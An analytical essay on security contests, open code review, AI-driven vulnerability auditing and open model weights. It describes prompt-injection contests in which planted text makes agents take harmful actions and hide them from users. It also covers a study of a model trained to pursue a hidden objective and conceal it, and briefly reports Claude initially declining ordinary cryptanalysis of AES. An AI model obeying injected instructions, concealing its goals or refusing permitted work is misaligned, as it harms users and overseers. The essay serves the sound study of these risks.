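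Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* that attacks on the Pixel 10 earned 44 percent of the prize money. The phone was not necessarily the weakest product there, because large prizes attract skilled people even to targets that are hard to break, and nobody brings an attack on a product that isn't on the contest's list.

A contest's goal also determines which findings count. If contestants must take over a device and doing so requires three weaknesses, someone who has found only one has no qualifying result. But a takeover is easy to judge, because everyone in the room can see whether it worked. It is harder to judge whether a song still sounds right or a chatbot's answer is harmful.

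### The Washington voting trial

In 2010, Washington, D.C., planned to let voters living overseas return their ballots through a website. Officials first published the source code, then held a mock election and invited anyone to test the system or try to break into it.

In *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System*, Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues (2012) describe how their team of four from the University of Michigan accepted the invitation. After a few hours of reading the code, they found a serious vulnerability caused by a small mistake in a single line. Within 48 hours of the system's launch, they had almost complete control of the election server. They changed every vote and worked out how nearly everyone had voted. They also found a 937-page file containing the real voters' login details, which would have let them vote in the actual election a few days later.

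To see whether officials would notice the attack, the team altered the page that thanked people for voting so that it played the University of Michigan's fight song. Officials took the servers down about 36 hours later, and they learned of the problem only because someone on a mailing list asked what the tune was. The city's intrusion detection system couldn't read the encrypted traffic that carried the attack. Meanwhile, the team watched the server room through the city's unsecured webcams, and the staff looked relaxed until they learned of the attack.

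A contest can show that defenders are slow to detect attacks only if the target is a working system with its usual staff. Contestants who attack a copy in a laboratory learn nothing about how the staff would respond.

The trial led officials to drop their plan to accept ballots online that November, but the system's flaws nearly went unnoticed. The city announced the start date only three days in advance, and testers couldn't be sure they were safe from legal action. Wolchok and colleagues checked the server's logs and found only a handful of simple, failed attacks by other people. If the Michigan team had been busy that week, officials would probably have seen no successful attacks and opened the system to real voters. Switzerland has since run much longer public tests of its own voting systems.

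### The SDMI challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music-industry companies, set much stricter rules. In September 2000 it gave the public about three weeks to defeat six technologies for preventing music piracy. Four were watermarks, faint signals hidden in a recording. Contestants had to make a watermark undetectable without audibly damaging the music, and an automatic online service checked their entries.

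Craver, McGregor and colleagues report in *Reading Between the Lines* that SDMI gave contestants less information than a real pirate would have had. For one of the two technologies that weren't watermarks, SDMI gave them no music to analyse. For the other, the judging service rejected even SDMI's own correct examples, and SDMI never repaired it. The service did confirm that the researchers had defeated all four watermarks.

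SDMI officially concluded that contestants had broken one of the six technologies. According to eWeek's *Sound Hack?* (2001), several groups that hadn't followed the official rules, including Craver and colleagues, said they had broken four. The $10,000 prize was open only to people who signed a confidentiality agreement, and Craver and colleagues gave up their claim to it in order to publish. There was also some dispute about whether their attacks had harmed the sound too much to count.

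In April 2001, SDMI's lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, warned the team that publishing its results could bring legal action under a US copyright law. He said publication wasn't allowed under the click-through agreement that everyone accepted to download the challenge music. The team withdrew its paper from a workshop that month, as Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reports. Craver and colleagues published it later that year at a conference of the computing association USENIX.

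Oppenheim told eWeek that the challenge was a legitimate test and that the companies behind the technologies wouldn't reveal many details without a confidentiality agreement. They may well have had trade secrets to protect. But university researchers, who are among those best able to analyse a watermark, usually want to publish what they find. David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, read the rules and decided not to take part.

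### What surviving a contest proves

Two years before the SDMI contest, Bruce Schneier argued in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) that a system that survives a contest isn't clearly more trustworthy than one that never faced one. Organisers often withhold information that a real attacker would have, and they define winning so narrowly that a serious weakness may not count. Organisers also don't control the analysis. If ten people spend 100 hours each, they may all try the same things, or none of them may be competent. Prizes also seldom pay for the work. At $125 an hour, Schneier's conservative rate for a competent analyst, $10,000 covers 80 hours, and the analyst may well win nothing.

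FEAL is an encryption method from the 1980s. Its designers published an encrypted message and offered a prize to the first person to decode it. Nobody won, but cryptographers have since broken FEAL repeatedly and agree that its design was bad.

How much reassurance survival should give depends on how likely the contest was to expose a weakness. Suppose an observer thinks there is a chance w that the system has a serious weakness, and that the contest would reveal such a weakness with probability d. If nobody succeeds, the observer should lower the first figure to

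w(1 − d) / (w(1 − d) + 1 − w).

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a system has a serious weakness. If a contest would find an existing weakness 20 percent of the time, surviving the contest lowers the chance of a weakness only to 44 percent. If the contest would find it 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Survival can therefore be good evidence, but only if someone can show that the contest was likely to find a serious weakness, and organisers rarely can. In the Washington trial, that likelihood depended on whether one team happened to take part. In *Hacking Trial Breaks D.C. Internet Voting System*, Schneier worried that people would read too much into a good result from a contest like that one.

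Schneier's 1998 complaint about narrow rules still holds, but some other parts of his argument are out of date. He thought that a prize of $1 million would start to interest experts but that most companies couldn't afford one. Pwn2Own now pays more than that in a single week, though to many winners. The AI contests described below also record every attempt, so readers can see how much effort went into the attack, though they can't easily see how varied it was.

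Schneier makes exceptions for contests on problems that researchers already want to solve, such as the security company RSA's challenges to factor large numbers. He was also running his own contest for Twofish, an encryption method he had helped design. The whole method was public, and the contest paid $10,000 for the best criticism of it, in any form.

### Contests for AI models

AI developers began using public contests in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. More than 2,000 visitors tried to make chatbots from eight companies misbehave. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop, enough to provoke a false statement or a biased answer but hardly enough to develop a new kind of attack.

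Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped to organise the event, went on to run other exercises with governments. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three from late 2024. The first was open to any adult living in the US, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film guide. The organisers drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held in person at a security conference. In the other exercise, in Singapore, people from nine countries looked for cultural bias in their own languages. Organisers of these exercises recruit for variety more than for skill, because a native speaker is much more likely than other contestants to notice that a chatbot's answer is insulting in that language, even if the others are better at breaking software.

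Contests with larger prizes attract people who specialise in attacking models. The company Gray Swan AI hosted two such contests on its website, both with AI agents as the targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the one that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later one that lasted three weeks.

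| | 2025 agent competition | 2026 prompt-injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| People | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

The 2025 contestants tried to make agents break their rules, for example by getting an agent to reveal another patient's medical records. They could talk to the agent or plant instructions in material it would read. Some prizes rewarded the number of successes, and others rewarded speed or being the first to break a model. AI systems judged the entries, and contestants could appeal to human experts. Every model failed at least once in every scenario it faced.

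*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a much higher success rate for the same competition than the one in the table. The average was 12.7 percent, with 5.7 percent for attacks by conversation and 27.1 percent for planted instructions. The paper divides successes by user sessions, and a session can probably contain several of the 1.8 million attempts. Neither figure is wrong, but the gap between 12.7 percent in one contest and 3.2 percent in another comes mostly from their different denominators.

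The second contest set a harder task, so even the two similar rates in the table don't show that agents' defences stayed the same between the contests.

### The 2026 competition

Contestants in the 2026 competition could attack only by prompt injection. They wrote text that an attacker might plausibly control, such as an email or a comment in a program's code, and the agent read it while doing a job for a user. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign that anything was wrong. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program usually checked the action, and an AI judge scored the answer.

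Contestants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, and nearly 13 percent of those submitted succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues calculate each model's success rate over all attempts, submitted or not. These rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

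They describe these results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack, because contestants knew more than a real attacker normally would. Contestants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked some developers to switch off the extra filters that normally protect their models.

In other respects the rates are too low. They include every early draft of an attack, whereas a criminal could practise in private and then send thousands of people the version that works. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and reran them on every model. The success rate rose from 8.5 to 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.5 to 2.5 percent on Opus 4.5. The 44 of these attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time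 on each of the other models. The contest also didn't allow attacks that take several turns. I therefore think the rates probably overestimate how often an attacker's first try would work, but they aren't an upper limit on what a patient attacker could achieve.

### Who attacked which model

A contest's success rate also depends on who attacked which model. Suppose experts succeed against either of two equally secure models 10 percent of the time, and beginners 1 percent. If experts make 20 percent of the attempts on one model and 80 percent of those on the other, the measured rates will be 2.8 percent and 8.2 percent.

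The timing of attacks can also skew results. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, when contestants had already learned what worked on other models, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the attack success rate against o3.

The organisers of the 2026 contest tried to limit the problem by giving the models false names, different for each contestant, and making the model that appeared by default effectively random. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher success rates. But a head count doesn't measure skill, and a few experts had a disproportionate influence on the results.

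Running the same attacks on every model is a better check because the attackers' choices matter less. The ranking stayed broadly the same, with the Claude models still the hardest to break. But Alibaba's Qwen3 VL replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the easiest, failing 53 percent of the time.

The mix of attackers may also explain some strange results from another contest, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran to test defences against prompt injection and described in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Contestants attacked the same task with and without a defence and didn't know which version they faced. With one defence in place, the success rate of attacks fell from 10.9 to 2.7 percent against Grok 4 but rose from 28.8 to 43.7 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The defence could have made Gemini easier to fool, but it is also quite possible that better or more practised contestants attacked the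 defended version.

### Why successes rose in a straight line

In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks on each model grew at a nearly constant rate as attempts accumulated. In bug bounties, by contrast, findings become rarer as hunters use up the easy bugs.

The main reason is probably that the two kinds of program count different things. A bounty program counts distinct vulnerabilities, and the developer eventually fixes most of them. In the contest, nobody repaired the models between attempts, so a successful attack could work again. Contestants could adapt it to another scenario or change a few words, and each new version counted. The organisers removed only exact copies used on the same model and scenario.

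A simple model shows the difference. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, then n attempts produce pn successes on average, which is a straight line. At the contest's overall rate of 3.2 percent, each further 1,000 attempts would add about 32. Now suppose a program contains N vulnerabilities, and each attempt has a chance q of finding any particular one. The expected number of distinct vulnerabilities found after n attempts is

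N(1 − (1 − q)^n).

If a system has 100 vulnerabilities and each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of finding any given one, the first 1,000 attempts find about 63, the next 1,000 find 23 more, and the third 1,000 find only nine. Real vulnerabilities differ in difficulty, so testers find the easy ones quickly and keep finding hard ones slowly for years.

Many of the contest's successful attacks seem to have exploited the same underlying weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues compared the wording of the successful attacks and found a group of 63 that were almost identical. One contestant had written them all, and they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Several models' lines also became steeper for a while, possibly because contestants were reusing a good approach they had found. A plot of new approaches instead of successes would probably have flattened.

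The $4.60 per success in an AI contest and the $12,900 per vulnerability at Pwn2Own pay for different things, so the lower price is not a bargain. A Pwn2Own finding is a distinct fault that a developer can usually fix. An AI contest mostly produces thousands of examples of a few general weaknesses, which developers can use to train and test later models.

### People against automated attackers

Contests are slow and expensive to run, so developers would like to replace the contestants with software. Nasr and colleagues tested how close software had come by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but those tests usually used a fixed list of old attacks or a weak automated attacker, so they showed little about how secure the defences were. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence and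 put much more effort into them, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

People and software both attacked some of these defences, so their results could be compared directly. More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $8,000 for first place and $200 in each challenge for the shortest attack that worked. The automated attacker used a language model to propose an attack, look at the result and try to improve it, up to 800 times. Contestants and the automated attacker both faced the same 29 scenarios, each combining a model with a defence.

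In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69 percent of them. The comparison favours the contestants, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the software had only one run at each. If each run had an independent 69 percent chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed in 97 percent of scenarios (1 − 0.31³). The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others and a second run often fails where the first did.

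Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the automated attacker, and the other two people did worse than the automated attacker. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. So the automated attacker was about as good as a dedicated contestant, but it couldn't match a crowd of people with different ideas.

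The language model that proposed the attacks was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced with much more capable models. A current model would probably do better, but the systems under attack have changed too, so the 69 percent is a poor guide to how people and software would compare today.

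## Publishing source code and designs

The Michigan team found the first vulnerability in Washington's voting system by reading its source code. When a developer publishes source code, as Switzerland has done for its online voting system, anyone can search it for flaws without registering or meeting a deadline. The same is true of published encryption designs. However, no one is required to search, and there is usually no record of who did.

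### What readers and attackers can each find

Source code shows which rare conditions change what a program does, while black-box testers, who can't see the code, have to hit on those conditions by luck. Suppose a programmer has left a secret master password of 12 lowercase letters in a login page. A tester who sees only the page may need up to 26^12 guesses, or about 95 million billion, while someone who reads the code may need a minute. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a Firefox bug that appeared only when a web page built a table with more than 65,535 rows. Fuzzers, which feed software odd inputs to see what breaks, had missed it for years.

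Source code doesn't show how an organisation has set up a program, whether it runs an outdated version, or whether its staff would notice an intruder. Nobody could have discovered Washington's unsecured webcams from the voting system's code. Even a mistake in the code can be hard to confirm by reading alone, because another part of the program may make it harmless. When Mozilla first asked AI models such as GPT-4 to read high-risk code, the models raised too many false alarms for the method to be practical. The method worked much better once models could also write and run a test for each suspected bug and discard those they couldn't reproduce.

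Publishing a design lets readers find flaws that every program built from it will share, however careful the programmers are. It doesn't reveal mistakes that individual programmers make when turning the design into code.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and Raymond's claim

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key. An army can replace a stolen key quickly but may need years to replace a whole system. Cryptographers still follow this rule, which they call Kerckhoffs's principle. A designer can follow it without publishing anything, by assuming that attackers already know the design. The case for publishing also depends on well-meaning readers finding enough weaknesses, early enough, to outweigh the help that attackers get.

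The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known version of that claim in his late-1990s essay on open-source software, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and named the rule Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. He meant that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon pin down almost any problem, and someone will see how to fix it.

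This is most plausible for bugs that people run into during ordinary use. Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan point out in *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (2015) that vulnerabilities differ in kind from those bugs because they concern what someone can abuse. A program can work correctly for millions of users and still contain a vulnerability that only a deliberately built input would trigger, so someone has to search for it.

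Suppose n people could read some code, each has a chance r of reading a given passage carefully, and a careful reader notices the weakness there with probability d. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − (1 − rd)^n.

The reviewers whom Edmundson and colleagues paid found, on average, about a third of the vulnerabilities. If a program has 10,000 users, each with a one in 10,000 chance of reading a flawed passage and a one in three chance of noticing the flaw if they do, the probability that at least one of them finds it is only 28 percent. Users who never read the code do not raise that probability. The estimate is also too optimistic, because readers often overlook the same mistakes.

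### Do more contributors mean fewer vulnerabilities?

Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Raymond's claim on the kernel, or core, of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They used the project's logs to identify which developers had changed each file, then compared this with the kernel's known vulnerabilities. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. This suggests that having too many developers change a file can make it less secure.

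*Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law and software security* (2010) extended an earlier study of the Linux kernel to the PHP language and Wireshark, a tool for analysing network traffic. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer developers.

These are correlations, and they could arise even if extra developers did no harm. A long, complicated file gives programmers more chances to make mistakes and also needs more people to work on it. Attackers and researchers probably study important files more closely too, so they find more of the vulnerabilities there. The studies also counted only people who changed the code. Someone who reads a file carefully and finds nothing wrong does not appear in the logs, so the results are weak evidence about readers,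 the people Raymond's claim is usually taken to be about.

### How long vulnerabilities survive

A more direct test is to measure how long a vulnerability stays in public code before someone fixes it. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues did this for nearly 6,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. For each fix, they traced the changed lines back through the project's history to estimate when a programmer had introduced the mistake. The estimate for a single vulnerability can be badly wrong, but the errors mostly cancel out in the average of a large sample.

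The average lifetime of a vulnerability was about four years, ranging from about two in Chromium, the browser project behind Chrome, to about seven in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. Lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. With a mean of four years, the share of vulnerabilities that last more than t years is e^(−t/4), so about 8 percent last more than ten. Under this distribution, a vulnerability that has already lasted ten years is no more likely to be found in the next year than a new one.

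Other studies give different figures, partly because they measure different things:

- *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), which covers projects on GitHub, also arrives at about four years, but by a method that probably overstates the time. It counts from the earliest version that might be affected.
- Li and Paxson (2017) took the median lifetime in each project, and the median of those medians was 438 days, as *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) notes. Their method gives a lower bound, and a median is normally well below the mean when a few vulnerabilities last for decades.
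- *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) counts only the time during which an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. That period starts when the developer releases the faulty version and ends when users install the patch.

All these studies leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, so the true lifetimes are longer. The average can also rise because reviewers are getting better. If a project fixes 100 vulnerabilities with an average age of four years, and a new tool then uncovers 20 more that are 20 years old, the average rises to 6.7 years even though the code is safer.

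### Heartbleed and xz

Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, is the usual counterexample to Raymond's claim. A feature released in March 2012 did not check a message's stated length against its actual length. An attacker could overstate the length and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys. The programmer and the colleague who reviewed the change both missed the bug, and it became public only in April 2014.

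Heartbleed's two years in the code were short compared with the vulnerability lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, and very short for OpenSSL. People remember it because so many websites depended on OpenSSL, which had only one full-time developer. A researcher at Google found the error by reading the code line by line. Engineers at the security company Codenomicon found it independently at about the same time, with a tool that tested running systems. People reading the code and black-box testers could therefore both have found it earlier.

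The blog post *Are All Bugs Shallow?* argues that Heartbleed doesn't refute Linus's law, and that the fault lies in how open-source projects are maintained. The diagnosis is fair, but it nearly makes the law impossible to refute. If every missed bug only proves that too few people were looking, developers can't use the law to work out how many readers are enough.

The backdoor in xz, a file-compression program found in most versions of Linux, was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, gained the trust of the overworked maintainer, and became a maintainer too. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version that could have let the holder of a particular key take over many Linux servers.

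Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed about five weeks later that remote logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual. He wasn't looking for an attack, but he investigated the delay and found the backdoor before it reached most stable versions of Linux. Jia Tan had hidden the harmful code in what looked like test files and had put the instructions that activated it only in the packaged release, so people who read the code in the public repository would have had little chance of finding the backdoor.

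Open source let the attacker, a stranger to the project, become a maintainer. It also let Freund trace a small delay to its cause, though he first noticed the delay on a running system, not by reading the code.

### How public fixes help attackers

The studies of disclosure showed that attackers can learn about a vulnerability from its patch. With open-source software, they can often see the fix before its release, because programmers add it to the public code first. Li and Paxson found that attackers who watched these changes could often get a head start of weeks or months. They also found that 26.4 percent of security issues had no patch 30 days after disclosure, according to the summary in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026).

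Sometimes a fix never reaches the version that people use, which the researcher Roi Nisimi calls a "backport gap". In a podcast, he and Bressers (2026) discuss how these gaps used to be hard to find and have become easy to find. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy. He thinks AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks, which makes secrecy before a release less effective, and he wants projects to release fixes faster.

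Developers have reacted in opposite ways. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect users who are slow to update. Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public from the start. Stenberg admits in posts near *curl on OSS-Scanner* that this gives attackers slightly more time. But people were already using AI to search curl's announced fixes for omissions and similar mistakes, and he would rather have that help before the release. Over 90 percent of the reports in recent years were below high severity, so most of the work now happens in public. This is probably a reasonable trade-off for a small, overloaded team, though curl's users bear the risk.

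### Cryptographic competitions

Designers of encryption methods use open competitions to make sure that others read their designs. In those run by the US standards agency NIST, teams submit complete designs and researchers around the world try to break them. After a year or more, NIST drops the candidates that are broken or unattractive and starts another round with the rest. These competitions avoid much of what Schneier disliked about cracking contests, because the attackers have all the information and any weakness counts. Researchers have a reason to take part even without a prize, since breaking a candidate makes a good publication.

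NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) by publishing the candidate designs for outsiders to test. It received 15 candidates in 1998, including Bruce Schneier's Twofish, and picked the winner in 2000. In 2016 it called for cryptographic methods that would resist quantum computers, which could one day break many of the methods now in use.

One of the entries was SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key. It was based on a design from 2011 and had survived three rounds of review by July 2022, when NIST kept it for a fourth. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a theorem from 1997 that few cryptographers knew, so someone could have found it at any time since the design first appeared. Many cryptographers had reviewed SIKE over the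 years, but hardly any of them knew the relevant mathematics.

HAWK, a digital signature method, was submitted in a later call. It had survived two rounds and two years of expert review when one Anthropic researcher set Claude Mythos Preview to work on it. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave the model project management advice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing charges.

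HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice, but had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. Mythos Preview found one, and the resulting attack roughly halves HAWK's key strength. Keys would have to be twice as large to give the same protection, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

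The expected work to attack the smallest version fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack should take under four hours on a server with 96 processor cores. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

In both cases the competition worked, because the weakness came out before NIST had approved the method. But SIKE and HAWK show that the number of years a design has survived is a poor measure of how well people have examined it. HAWK was one of 40 candidates in its first round, and nobody knows how many hours experts spent on it.

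### AI auditors in 2026

The oldest vulnerability that Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview by April 2026 was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used it to remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD. Anthropic ran about a thousand searches of the system for under $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen other findings. The search that found the old vulnerability cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which search would find it. Another vulnerability had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. Anthropic reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

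The results looked different once people had checked them:

| Code | What AI reported | What people confirmed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 open-source projects, by May | 1,752 high or critical vulnerabilities that people then checked | 1,587 real, 1,094 of them high or critical |
| Firefox 150, April | Total not published | 271 security bugs fixed, 180 of them high severity |
| curl, May | Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities | One, of low severity |
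| Six open-source projects, autumn | Thousands of raw findings | 99 private reports |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and its checkers were mostly security firms Anthropic had hired. The last row comes from a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, which Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

Mozilla's count of 180 covers bugs that could be dangerous. The company rates a bug as high severity based on how the program crashes, and generally doesn't build an attack to see whether it would work. An attacker would usually need to combine several such bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection.

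Claude's severity ratings seem too high. Garrity (2026) calculates in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had assessed by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings, more than the 202 its ledger then listed as fixed. Holding findings back for review has a drawback too, since maintainers had already patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them.

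The curl result was the least impressive. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) concludes that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. But curl wasn't a typical target, because other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes there in the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities. Stenberg thinks projects that haven't used such tools will probably find a huge number of flaws. By May 2026, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in 28 years, an average of fewer than seven a year. By mid-November, it had confirmed 81 for 2026.

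#### The cost of fixing

Fixing these bugs takes much more human work than finding them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg quotes Contrast Security on a scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take an engineer 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, before fixing anything. Contrast Security sells security products, so it has an interest in making raw AI scans look expensive, but Stenberg's own estimate for reports to curl is higher, at hours to days each.

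Mozilla had the resources to fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and over 100 people contributed code. Volunteer projects have found it harder to keep up. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, however, and a patch took two weeks on average.

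The maintainers of curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that they could rest. Stenberg calls this possibly their best decision in a long while. In October they fixed 22 vulnerabilities in one release, including one of high severity (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). Maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey (Zorz, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026).

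### Why human readers missed so much

Lack of time explains much of why bugs go unnoticed in published code. Stenberg has seen AI tools report only familiar kinds of vulnerability in curl. Human readers already knew how to recognise these mistakes, but few had time to check every line, let alone every combination of settings. Some bugs would have been hard to find even with more time, such as a 15-year-old Firefox bug that appeared only when several distant parts of the browser interacted in an unusual way.

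Reputation may also have kept people away. When Anthropic asked Claude to look for better attacks on AES, it at first declined because people had studied AES more than any other cipher of its kind. After some encouragement, it found a way to make the best attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster. Full AES is unaffected. A human researcher has even more reason to avoid a problem that experts think is hopeless, because a year without results can damage a career. In its work on HAWK, Claude also nearly missed the decisive idea, which one agent dismissed as infeasible before another showed that it worked. A human reviewer could have dropped the same idea without anyone knowing.

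Still, careful human work seems to have improved security where people did it. The May audit of curl found nothing wrong in the parts that people and tools had studied most. In Firefox, AI models repeatedly tried to escape the browser's protections using a method that outside researchers had previously used, but they failed because Mozilla had since redesigned the part of the program it targeted.

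The AI audits may have missed things too. The May report on curl listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are errors in how a program uses the computer's memory. The high-severity weakness that an Anthropic researcher later reported was such an error, because curl kept using memory it had already released. Unless someone introduced it after May, the first audit missed it. Stenberg wants to keep scanning curl with Mythos and other models until they stop finding new problems.

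## Publishing the weights of AI models

A developer who publishes an AI model's weights gives outsiders billions of numbers set by a training process. These numbers are much harder to read than source code, but anyone who has them can run, measure and alter the model in ways that a chat window doesn't allow.

### What the weights add

People who use a model through a chat window or a programming interface depend on the developer for every answer. The developer can record and limit their requests, and close their accounts. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run as many tests as their computers allow without the developer seeing them.

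The weights also let a tester compute gradients. A gradient shows how much a tiny change in each input number would change an output, such as the probability of a forbidden answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a 20-word request becomes 80,000 numbers inside the model. A tester who could only measure outputs would need about 80,001 runs to estimate the gradient, one for the original request and one for each altered number. With the weights, one forward and one backward pass through the model give all 80,000 values, so an automated search for flaws needs far fewer runs.

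A tester can also record the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) or retrain the model to find abilities it doesn't normally show.

Researchers mostly study activations, because no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "refuse questions about poisons". Sparse autoencoders, a common tool, break activations into features that people can try to label. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that produces ordinary sentences instead. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training favours explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction, but they can still be wrong. Some mention phrases that aren't in the text the model was processing, which a tester can catch by checking that text. A tester can't easily check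 a claim about the model's reasoning.

### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers who see only inputs and outputs can't examine a model thoroughly. There are too many possible inputs to try, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses bias the result. They also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

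White-box access reduces these problems, but Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who finds that a hiring model marks down certain applicants could then look for the cause in the training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access, and it shows how the system behaves, whatever happens inside it. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, so the two papers are compatible. Researchers have since tried to measure how much more auditors find when they get deeper access.

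### A model with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a secret flaw and another group looks for it. The organisers know the right answer, which nobody does in an audit of an ordinary model.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. Invented documents had led it to believe that these graders had odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. The model acted on dozens of these supposed preferences, and the researchers also trained it to hide why it did so.

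Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three that had the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data for the source of the model's strange behavior, and tried to provoke revealing answers.

The black-box group had only one team, so the result could partly reflect differences in skill. The weights and the training data were also provided together, so the game couldn't show which mattered more.

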